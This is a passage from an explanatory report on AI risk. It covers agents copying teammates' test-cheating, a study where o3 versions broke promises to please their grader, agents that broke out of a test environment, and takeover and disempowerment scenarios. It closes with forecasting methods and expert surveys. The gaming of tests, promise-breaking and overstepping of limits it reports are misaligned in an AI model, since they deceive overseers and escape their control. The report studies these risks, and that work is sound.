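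Cheating spread even when it was caught. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always with a rejection next to it, 59 went on to cheat. Warnings from honest teammates worked better. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning cut that to 12, and two cut it to 2. But when the record included an accepted cheat, 82 percent of agents still cheated after a warning.

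A company could easily overlook this kind of harm. Code that cheats passes its tests, so the company would record it as a success, and the fault might appear much later in a product that customers depend on. If the company tested each agent alone, it would find the 7 percent figure but not the 94 percent.

The results don't measure how often agents cheat in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a test that no honest agent could pass. If one real task in 200 has such a test, a cheating rate of 94 percent on those tasks means agents cheat on fewer than one task in 200 overall. Cheating did not always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread from neighbour to neighbour on the first problem, but on the second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

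Models also differ widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did. A company that wants to know its own risk would have to test the models it uses, working in teams, and check how often its real tasks contain a faulty test.

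## How AI could do greater harm in the long run

The agents in Vaid's experiments wrote code to pass a faulty test, even though they were told not to. One such cheat does little damage. But some researchers think that much more capable systems with a similar tendency could escape human control. This is one of several ways AI could do far more harm than it does today.

A forecaster can't count harms that haven't happened, but can break each route to harm into steps and assess the evidence for each one. In the table, a step is observed if someone has documented it, inferred if it follows from evidence about present systems or from known incentives, and speculative if it has no close precedent.

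| Route | Observed | Inferred | Speculative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Some models do what they expect to score well, against their developers' wishes | They behave worse where nobody can check their work | They take power, and people cannot stop them |
| Gradual disempowerment | AI does some work and makes some decisions that people used to | Institutions that need people less serve them less | People everywhere lose their influence for good |
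| Concentration of power | Governments use AI to find and identify opponents | Rulers need fewer people to cooperate with them | A small group keeps power indefinitely |
| Catastrophic misuse | Attackers use AI to automate cyberattacks | AI makes more destructive attacks easier too | An attack does damage from which humanity never recovers |
| Present harms as contributors | AI is involved in surveillance, false news and rivalry between states | These make wars and pandemics harder to prevent or handle | A catastrophe follows that people would otherwise have avoided |

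On every route, the most harmful step is also the one with the least evidence.

### Loss of control

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests. It could begin with reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The grader is often a program, such as one that checks whether the model's code passes tests.

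A model may learn from this to do what its developers intend, or it may learn to predict what the grader will reward and do that instead. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, calls the second tendency reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader and checked whether the models' behaviour changed too.

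They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only to make it more capable, with no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool and choose between keeping the promise and finishing a coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

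| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke 87 percent of its promises in the first column, where OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. If it had been following the leaders, it would have kept most of them. In one record, which the researchers chose as a clear example, the model recalled that the leaders regard any broken commitment as a failure. It then reasoned that its work is usually graded on whether the tests pass, made the promise and broke it.

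A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. The grader's influence, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew during training. The results changed much less when the documents left out the grader and set users, OpenAI's leaders and European law against each other. The late version had apparently become more responsive to the grader specifically.

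Training that rewards cheating can strengthen a model's tendency to favour the grader's choice. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two other models on coding tasks in a way that taught them to tamper with the tests. On one of the harmless preferences, the average shift towards the grader's choice was 33 percentage points for the ordinary version of the first model and 86 for the cheating version. For the second model, the shift was 2 points for the ordinary version and 15 for the cheating version.

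These results come from experiments that planted beliefs in the models and used mostly short coding tasks, and the rise during training comes from a single run. The percentages don't describe the o3 that the public used, because the versions in the experiment had no safety training. The researchers did observe that reinforcement learning can produce a model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes.

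A reward-seeking model would have no particular reason to behave well where no grader is present. Where the grader is flawed, the model would produce work that looks right but may not be, which is a serious problem if people use AI for research they can't check themselves. Safety tests would also become less informative, because a model that is good at pleasing graders would please the people who run the tests. Even training against bad behaviour might only teach the model where people are checking.

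The last step is for capable systems to act on a large scale against people's interests. A model that treats a high score as an end in itself might try to seize control of the scoring. Another might please its graders only to avoid modification, and stop once they can no longer affect it. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. They went well beyond the limits set for them, but this was far less than holding on to power while people try to take it back.

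### Whether AI systems would seek power

The usual argument for that last step is instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal. A system can't fetch coffee or cure cancer after someone switches it off, and money, information and computers would help it do either. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) summarises a version by the philosopher Leonard Dung, who argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, partly because doing so would serve a wide range of goals.

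In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that agents do not pursue everything that would be useful to them. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The argument he criticizes works only if AI systems want power so much that they would accept disempowering everyone else to get it. Small mistakes in training won't necessarily produce such systems. For example, an AI that values green tea slightly too highly has the wrong goals, but it isn't a threat to humanity.

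Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. The best-known attempt, by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021, shows that for most possible goals it is better to keep more options open. In a simplified example, an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room that leads to any one of three others. If we know nothing about the agent's goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75 percent chance that it will prefer the room.

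Thorstad responds by replacing shutdown with a dreamland that the agent can never leave, where it can count sheep in nine different ways. Nine of the twelve outcomes are now harmless, so by the same reasoning there is a 75 percent chance that the agent will choose dreamland. If this would work on a real system, the danger is easy to remove. But a clever agent might see the nine ways of counting sheep as much the same, in which case counting outcomes is a poor way to predict what it will do. Thorstad adds that training does not produce goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady crossing the road than to help her, but that doesn't make most people likely to harm her.

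*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper and defends part of the original argument. Tarsney agrees that power is useful for most goals, but finds that this often doesn't let us predict an agent's choices. For example, owning a laboratory and owning a newspaper bring different kinds of power, and we can't say which is greater without knowing what the agent wants. We can predict more confidently that an agent will seek power when it has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. Present systems have no such chance, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of how systems that had one would behave.

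Thorstad's reassurance about language models is less convincing than his logic. He told GPT-4o, by then an old model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a model can give the right answer and still not act on it. The late version of o3 sometimes recalled that OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty and broke its promise anyway. Unlike GPT-4o, that version had no safety training, so neither example tells us much about a far more capable future system that has had it.

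*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a 2023 review in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. Højmark's experiment has since strengthened an early step in the argument for a large risk, but not the later step that Thorstad disputes.

### Gradual disempowerment

People could also lose control without any AI system trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Even if people never deliberately used votes, strikes or purchases to influence institutions, those institutions would have to keep them fed, educated and fairly content because they depend on their work. If AI can do that work instead, much of this pressure disappears.

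The economy is the simplest case. Consumers account for about 70 percent of spending in the United States, and workers have received roughly 60 percent of national income for more than a century. A café sells coffee because its customers have money, and most of them have money because they work. Earlier machines replaced particular tasks, such as weaving, and left people the rest. A machine that could do nearly all mental work more cheaply would leave people with much less work that employers would pay for. Companies that kept human workers would lose business to companies that didn't, so even managers who disliked the change would have to go along with it.

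Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people get richer through investments or government payments, but their share of economic decisions keeps shrinking. In a more extreme outcome, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes much the same sequence, from widespread use of AI to lost jobs to unmet basic needs. Early prosperity wouldn't rule out the extreme outcome. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them.

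Governments could break this sequence by taxing AI companies and giving people an income. But governments also depend on workers, whose taxes pay for almost everything governments do, and this gives them a reason to educate people and, over time, to share power with them. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by AI profits to a rentier state, which lives off income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore its citizens. The comparison is evidence that AI revenue would weaken a government's reason to educate people and share power, but it isn't proof. Norway gets a great deal of money from oil and is still a democracy, though it already was one when it found the oil.

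Retired people also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them. They can vote, and younger workers expect to retire one day. It is much harder to know whether voting would protect people enough if hardly anyone worked, because no country has been in that situation.

The argument about culture is less familiar. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so a belief that destroyed its believers tended to die out with them. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, select and pass on most of what people read, an idea could spread because it suits the AI systems, even if it harms people. AI could also test millions of messages to find the most addictive or divisive ones, faster than societies learn to resist them.

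The closest thing to an observed case is Sydney, an unstable and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about Sydney, their articles became training data, and people found they could easily get later models from other companies to behave the same way. This did little harm, but it shows that a pattern of behavior can pass from one AI system to another through human culture without anyone planning it.

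States regulate companies and culture influences states, but Kulveit and colleagues think these influences could make the institutions worse as easily as they could correct them. Suppose AI puts most people out of work, and the government supports them with payments. The payments solve the economic problem, but people now depend on a government that no longer depends on them. If they then ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, it gains control over what they read as well. AI companies, meanwhile, can spend their growing profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades.

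Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this story includes all the feedback that would worsen disempowerment and none that would limit it. People notice when they are losing out, and they organise. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win limits on AI. The workers whom AI threatens now are often highly skilled, which may help them organise. The European Union, with its strong protections for workers, might also absorb the shock better than the United States, so a mixture of outcomes is more likely than disempowerment everywhere at once.

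This is a good objection to treating gradual disempowerment as the default, but a weaker reason to expect a good outcome. Jedlička accepts that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, and he expects serious conflict, perhaps before the most advanced AI arrives. Kulveit and colleagues have a partial reply, which is that AI surveillance and policing could stop protests before they grow. They also expect countries that hold back to lose ground to those that don't. Resistance is therefore more likely to work early, while employers and governments still need the people resisting.

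### Decisive and accumulative existential risk

A sudden AI takeover and a slow loss of human influence could both be existential catastrophes, but they would unfold very differently. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event that causes human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. In the standard thought experiment, someone tells a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and it wipes out humanity so that nobody can switch it off and so that it can use the material in human bodies.

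An accumulative existential risk comes from many smaller disruptions that weaken society over time, until an event it could otherwise have survived causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh illustrates this with an invented story set in 2040. In it, fake content has ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, surveillance has destroyed trust in governments, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust each other drift into war.

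Most of the problems in Kasirzadeh's story are larger versions of harms that already make the news. Researchers have often treated such harms as a separate subject from existential risk, which she thinks is a mistake.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a failure in one place can spread everywhere, as Covid-19 did. That explains why a collapse might be global, but not why it would be permanent. Covid reached almost every country, but most economies recovered within a few years. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the world is that complicated, and that monitoring could reveal when society is approaching a critical threshold. But she doesn't say where the thresholds are, so a forecaster can't yet use her account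 to tell a dangerous build-up from an ordinary run of bad news.

Gradual disempowerment builds up from many decisions, so it is accumulative in a broad sense, but it doesn't need the final crash in Kasirzadeh's definition. The electricity could stay on and the economy could keep growing while people lost their say in how either worked. Gradual disempowerment would therefore be harder to notice than the events of her story.

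Gradually handing over economic roles to AI could also make a sudden takeover more likely. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that it would be easier for AI systems to gather the resources for a takeover if people had already given them crucial roles in the economy.

### Concentration of power

In another scenario, AI systems follow instructions, and the danger comes from the people giving them. 80,000 Hours warns that a small group could use AI to gain unprecedented power over everyone else and then keep it.

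Even a dictator depends on the cooperation of many people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can delay or leak an order, and workers can strike. Kulveit and colleagues note that security forces can also overthrow a government, or stand aside while someone else does. If AI systems took over these jobs, a ruler would no longer need those people's cooperation. Unlike human officials, AI systems under reliable control would not build their own following or refuse an order on principle.

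Most of what has been observed on this route is surveillance. Russian police, for example, reportedly used facial recognition to find Nikolay Glukhin on the Moscow metro, though that case still involved police officers and a court. A plausible inference is that automating their work would remove a check on the state, because people have stopped rulers before by refusing to cooperate. The claim that a regime could then last indefinitely is speculative, since even a very secure ruler might face foreign enemies, a quarrel over succession or a failure of the AI systems.

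Companies could gain power in this way too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) gives the example of Australia's 2021 proposal to make technology platforms pay for news. Facebook responded by restricting Australian news outlets on its site, and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country. The companies and the government eventually reached an agreement, but few companies in other industries could put that kind of pressure on a government.

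Jedlička's objection applies here as well. He expects people whose livelihoods depend on AI to form a powerful bloc, and those who have lost out to organise against that bloc. A ruler would have to get through this conflict while still relying on human soldiers and officials. Even a fully automated army would need chips, electricity and repairs, which people could withhold until machines could provide them too. However, a government might only need to replace the people most likely to disobey.

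This route also complicates the case for solving loss of control. A ruler can rely on an AI army only if it obeys, so better methods for making AI do what its operators want would remove the danger of losing control but make this route easier. Rivalry between states adds to the problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that states seeking more international influence are likely to commission the most powerful systems and will want AI that serves their own interests, not humanity's.

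### Catastrophic misuse

Few people have the skill to cause destruction on a very large scale, and most of them don't want to. AI could weaken this protection by giving expert help to people who lack the skill. In autumn 2026, cyberattackers used AI to do work that once took trained people, which suggests that AI could also make other attacks easier, including ones with biological weapons. 80,000 Hours is particularly worried that AI could speed up research so much that new weapons arrive before anyone has built defences against them.

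One objection is that attackers need more than expert advice: they also have to obtain materials, do difficult practical work and avoid the police. AI may also help defenders at least as much as attackers. The cyberattacks partly support this objection, since ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all those that Britain's cybersecurity agency had seen. But many organisations hadn't followed good practice, and it is much easier to update software than to protect billions of people from a new disease. Governments have spent little on preventing biological attacks. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that the international convention against biological weapons had an annual budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant.

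### How present harms could contribute

Most of these routes depend on AI becoming much more capable. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that even without such advances, AI could add to existential risk by making other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. They call anything with this effect an "existential risk factor", Ord's term. A typical example is a war between great powers, which probably wouldn't kill everyone by itself but could lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

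We can write the contribution of a risk factor as a product:

added risk = risk of the catastrophe without the factor × proportional increase that the factor causes

Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a pandemic that ends civilisation is 1 in 1,000, and that widespread distrust of health advice raises it by a tenth. The distrust then adds 1 in 10,000 to the risk. A present harm can therefore be worth reducing because it makes a catastrophe more likely, as well as for the damage it does directly.

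One of their main examples is harm to public knowledge. Social media companies use AI to choose which posts people see, generally favouring those that keep people on the site. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that this promotes anger and falsehood, and leaves people less able to agree on basic facts. In a pandemic, people who don't trust the authorities may refuse to stay at home or get vaccinated. A divided public may also elect politicians who won't compromise, which makes it harder to pass laws on climate change and other long-term dangers.

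Surveillance could contribute more directly, by helping a repressive government become permanent. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen would count that as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. Cyberattacks matter partly because they could make nuclear war more likely. A state that can read its enemy's military secrets, or hide its own better, may be more tempted to strike first.

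The weakest step in these arguments is usually the size of the effect. AI fakes had little measurable influence on the 2024 elections, so we shouldn't assume that they would have a large one in a pandemic. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen are more concerned with the systems that choose which posts people see than with fakes, but they don't estimate how much of the public's distrust those systems caused. People rejected vaccines and believed conspiracy theories long before social media. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen acknowledge that AI might also reduce existential risk, for example by helping scientists respond to a new disease, but they don't estimate the net effect. They present their argument as a hypothesis.

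The argument about competition between states is stronger. If governments believe they are in a race to build advanced AI, they have less reason to spend time on safety and less attention to give to other dangers. This would raise the risk of losing control of AI even if the race never led to war. The danger depends less on what AI can do now than on what governments think their rivals are about to do with it, so even a mistaken belief about a rival's progress could lead them to take more risks.

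## How to estimate the probability of harms that have not happened

A government can do better than guess at the probability of harms that have never happened, such as an AI system taking over a country or helping to start a war between great powers. Forecasters have four main methods: they study the record of similar events, break the outcome into steps, look for early signs that a step is under way, and pool the judgment of people who know the subject.

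### Base rates

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable cases. It is most useful for a harm that already exists and may grow. Internet crime losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. If reported losses keep doubling every three years, they will reach about $42 billion in 2028 and $84 billion in 2031.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert forecast of the same losses for 2031 was $46 billion if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and $70 billion if it progressed rapidly. Both figures are below the simple extrapolation, so either growth will slow or the experts' forecasts were too low.

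Human extinction has never happened, so any estimate of its probability depends on what we compare AI with. No new technology has wiped out humanity, which suggests a very low risk. But if we think of advanced AI as the arrival of a more capable species, past cases suggest a much higher risk for the less capable one. A short record without a disaster is also not very reassuring, because an event with a 5 percent chance of happening each year has about a 60 percent chance of not happening for ten years.

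### Breaking an outcome into steps

When there is no good base rate, a forecaster can split the outcome into steps and estimate each one. For a loss of control, the steps might be that developers build AI capable of taking power (A), that some of these systems try to take it (B), that people fail to stop them early (C), and that people never regain control (D):

chance of all four = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B) × P(D, given A, B and C)

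The table illustrates this with invented figures. In each row, the low figure is the middle one divided by 1.5, and the high figure is the middle one multiplied by 1.5.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Developers build AI capable of taking power | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| B. Some systems try to take it | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| C. People fail to stop them early | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
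| D. People never regain control | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **All four** | **0.3%** | **1.4%** | **7.3%** |

Two sensible people could easily disagree about whether step B is 0.27 or 0.40, a factor of about 1.5. If one person is below a middle estimate by that factor at every step, and another is above it by the same factor, each final answer will be about five times away from the middle one, and the high answer will be about 26 times the low one. Errors partly cancel if some are too high and others too low, but often they don't, because someone who is generally optimistic about AI will tend to choose a low number each time.

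It is also easy to forget that the probability of step C is conditional on the earlier steps. If powerful systems are already trying to take control, safety testing has probably failed, so people's chance of stopping them is lower than it looks today. A forecaster who estimates step C from how well developers control present systems will underestimate its probability.

The 1.4 percent covers only one route. Suppose gradual disempowerment has a 2 percent chance of causing a permanent loss of human influence, catastrophic misuse has a 1 percent chance, and the three routes are independent. The chance that at least one of them happens is:

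1 − (0.986 × 0.98 × 0.99) = 4.3%

A forecaster who considered only the first route would report a third of the true figure. Leaving out a route can only make the total too low. Adding unnecessary steps also lowers the estimate, because each step means multiplying by another probability. Estimates can also be too high, because a detailed story about an AI takeover can feel more likely than a vague one, even though each added detail makes it less likely.

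### Early signs

When a step toward a harm has started to happen, the estimate should change, but how much depends on whether that step would also have happened if no harm were coming. Suppose a test result is three times as likely in a world heading for a loss of control as in one that isn't. Seeing it triples the odds, so an estimate of 1.4 percent rises to about 4 percent. If the result is equally likely in both worlds, the estimate shouldn't change.

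It is hard to say how far experiments such as the one by Højmark and colleagues should raise our estimate of the chance of a takeover. In that experiment, a version of o3 learned to follow its grader against its developers' wishes. The result makes one step towards a takeover better established, but we might expect to see it whether or not developers later fix the problem.

Some forecasters surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protections before AI could kill a tenth of the world's population. If they are right, a smaller disaster is evidence of danger, but it might also help prevent a larger one.

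### Asking 272 experts

Forecasters can also ask many experts and combine their answers. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the others, and the later rounds let experts correct a misreading of the question.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method to compare the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk taxonomy. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed all three rounds in September, October and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

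For each risk, each expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Thirty points on "severe" meant a 30 percent chance of severe harm. The experts did this for two scenarios. In the first, which the study calls business as usual, companies and governments continue their existing practices and add no further protections against AI risks. In the second, they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

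The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic harm if current trends continue. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophe on current trends (95% confidence interval) | Chance with mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
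| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Below 10% |

The order of these five means very little, because their severity scores are almost the same and the confidence intervals overlap. The first and third categories also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI with those capabilities could do through misuse, an accident or goals of its own. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong to either.

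The experts expected mitigation to make every risk less severe, but they still gave five risks a more than 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. They put the chance at 12 percent each for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm, and at 11 percent each for inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power. No risk fell below 5 percent. One expert called the concentration of power "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the companies developing AI are often the ones best placed to profit from it. The study did not define "pragmatic" efforts, to avoid steering the answers, so one expert may have imagined a strict new law and another a few voluntary standards.

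The experts also rated who was most exposed to each risk and who should deal with it. They considered AI's users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose AI.

The 18 risks are not independent, so their probabilities can't simply be combined into one number. A single cyberattack might count under several headings, and a race between states could make most of the other risks worse. If each risk had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85 percent. If the catastrophes instead overlapped as much as possible, the chance would be no higher than for the most likely risk alone, 21.5 percent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that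 the researchers warned against adding the figures up.

### What the experts meant by a catastrophe

The study's scale covered ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths counted as "catastrophic", but so did a financial loss of $100 billion, a collapse of infrastructure across a continent, a worldwide breakdown of truth and trust, and permanent authoritarian rule. If a risk could cause several kinds of harm, the experts had to use the highest level that any of them reached, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland. A large enough financial loss could therefore make a risk catastrophic even if nobody died.

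A hundred billion dollars is about a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026) quotes an expert who thought the question about inequality and unemployment was "severely flawed" for a related reason. If 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 a year each spend a year out of work, together they lose $10 million, even if everyone else benefits from AI. Two million such workers would lose $100 billion. That would be a serious recession for some professions, but few people would consider it as bad as a million deaths.

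The financial threshold was originally $10 billion. Saeri and colleagues raised it after testing the survey on six experts, because cybercrime was already causing more damage than that. The change left a gap in the scale, since "severe" still ended at $10 billion and a loss of $50 billion fit no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this gap and that the thresholds for different kinds of harm may not be equally severe. They suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

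The results don't show how many of the 21.5 percentage points for dangerous capabilities reflect deaths rather than financial losses or lost freedoms. So it would be wrong to report that experts see a one in five chance of such AI killing a million people by 2030. Saeri and colleagues compare their results with safety rules in other fields, under which a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable. That comparison would be stronger if the experts had estimated deaths alone.

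Average severity scores can also hide the risk of very large losses. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* calculates each score by multiplying each severity level, from 1 to 5, by its probability and adding the results. This treats the step from severe to catastrophic as no bigger than the step from negligible to minor. A risk that is certain to be severe scores 4, and so does a risk with a 50% chance of being substantial and a 50% chance of being catastrophic. In money, the first would cost at most $10 billion, while the second would have an expected loss of at least $50 billion. A policymaker who cares about the size of the loss should look at the chance of catastrophe before the average severity.

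Asking experts to divide points among severity levels may also have raised their estimates of the chance of catastrophe. Someone who knew nothing about a risk and spread the points evenly would give 20 percent to each level, including catastrophe. The top risks had an average severity of about 3.5, compared with 3 for even spreading, so the experts weren't only doing this. But many people are reluctant to leave a level with almost no points, which may help to explain why all 24 risks kept a 5 percent chance of catastrophe even with mitigation.

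The choice of experts probably shifted the estimates in the same direction. They were specialists in AI risk, some of them volunteers, and each rated the risks they worked on. They disagreed most about the chances of catastrophe, which were the figures that made the headlines, and especially about risks with no past cases to go on.

The five-year limit had the opposite effect. Saeri and colleagues chose it because it was short enough for experts to judge from current trends and long enough for AI to change a lot. But a loss of medical skill might take a decade to show up in cancer deaths, and the process that Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment could last much longer. Saeri and colleagues also suspect that experts could picture a catastrophic attack more easily than a catastrophic social trend. When all the experts were free to name their three greatest concerns, over-reliance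 on AI came eighth, although it ranked only twentieth by severity, so a low rank in this study is weak evidence that an accumulative harm is small.

### How the experts' ranking compares with the news and with government

The Delphi study used the same taxonomy as the counts of news articles and federal documents, so we can compare experts' worries with what reporters and officials write about. The table includes five of the risks that experts rated most likely to be catastrophic. The figure for environmental harm comes from PPC Land, the news shares from Allaham and colleagues, and the document counts from Hung and colleagues, who studied 684 documents.

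| Risk | Experts' chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Share of US articles on AI harms that cover its domain | Federal documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 20% | 123 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 37% | 21 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 20% | 38 |
| Environmental harm | 17% | 37% | 38 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 37% | 251 |

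Expert estimates and official attention differ most on the concentration of power. Experts thought it slightly more likely to be catastrophic than competition between developers or states, but twelve times as many federal documents mention competition. Environmental harm also gets little official attention, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's larger collection of documents shows the same two gaps.

Both are also among the five risks that experts thought would stay above 10 percent with mitigation. Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write mostly about risks that fit existing rules. If so, officials may write least about the risks that most need new rules.

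The press looks closer to the experts. Inequality, the environment, competition and the concentration of power all belong to the domain that American newspapers covered most, and misuse, which includes weapons and cyberattacks, came second. But the news figures are only for whole domains, so the 37 percent that appears three times in the table is a single figure for one domain. The 20 percent for system safety also covers very different stories. Allaham and colleagues found that in this domain left-wing American outlets wrote about unreliable chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humanity.

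The experts' ranking also differs from incident records on cyberattacks. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, which sorts incidents from 2015 to 2025, finds that most of those involving malicious people were frauds, scams or targeted attacks on individuals, and very few were cyberattacks. Yet the experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks near the top. The attacks of autumn 2026, which came after both the incident data and the ranking, suggest that the experts were right not to rely on the incident count.

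This comparison has limits. The articles end in October 2024, the documents end in January 2026, and the experts answered in late 2025, so some of the differences may come from timing. Language models sorted both the articles and the documents. The experts also read newspapers, so their concerns are not fully independent of the coverage. Most importantly, a mismatch doesn't show which group is wrong. For example, officials may neglect the concentration of power, or specialists in that subject may overrate it.

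### Superforecasters and experts

The Delphi experts had studied AI risk, but nobody had checked whether their forecasts tended to come true. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts about the next few months or years, often in subjects where they have no special training.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought the two kinds of people together in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the 169 participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to argue persuasively. The organizers hoped that people who disagreed about AI, pandemics or nuclear war would move closer to agreement after hearing each other's reasons.

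Experts and superforecasters had months to persuade each other about the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, but they hardly did. According to the Longterm Wiki, the median expert put the chance at 3 percent and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent, about an eightfold difference.

The institute has since checked its short-term forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025 (Forecasting Research Institute, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*). Both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcome on four of the questions, three of them about standard tests of language models.

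| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

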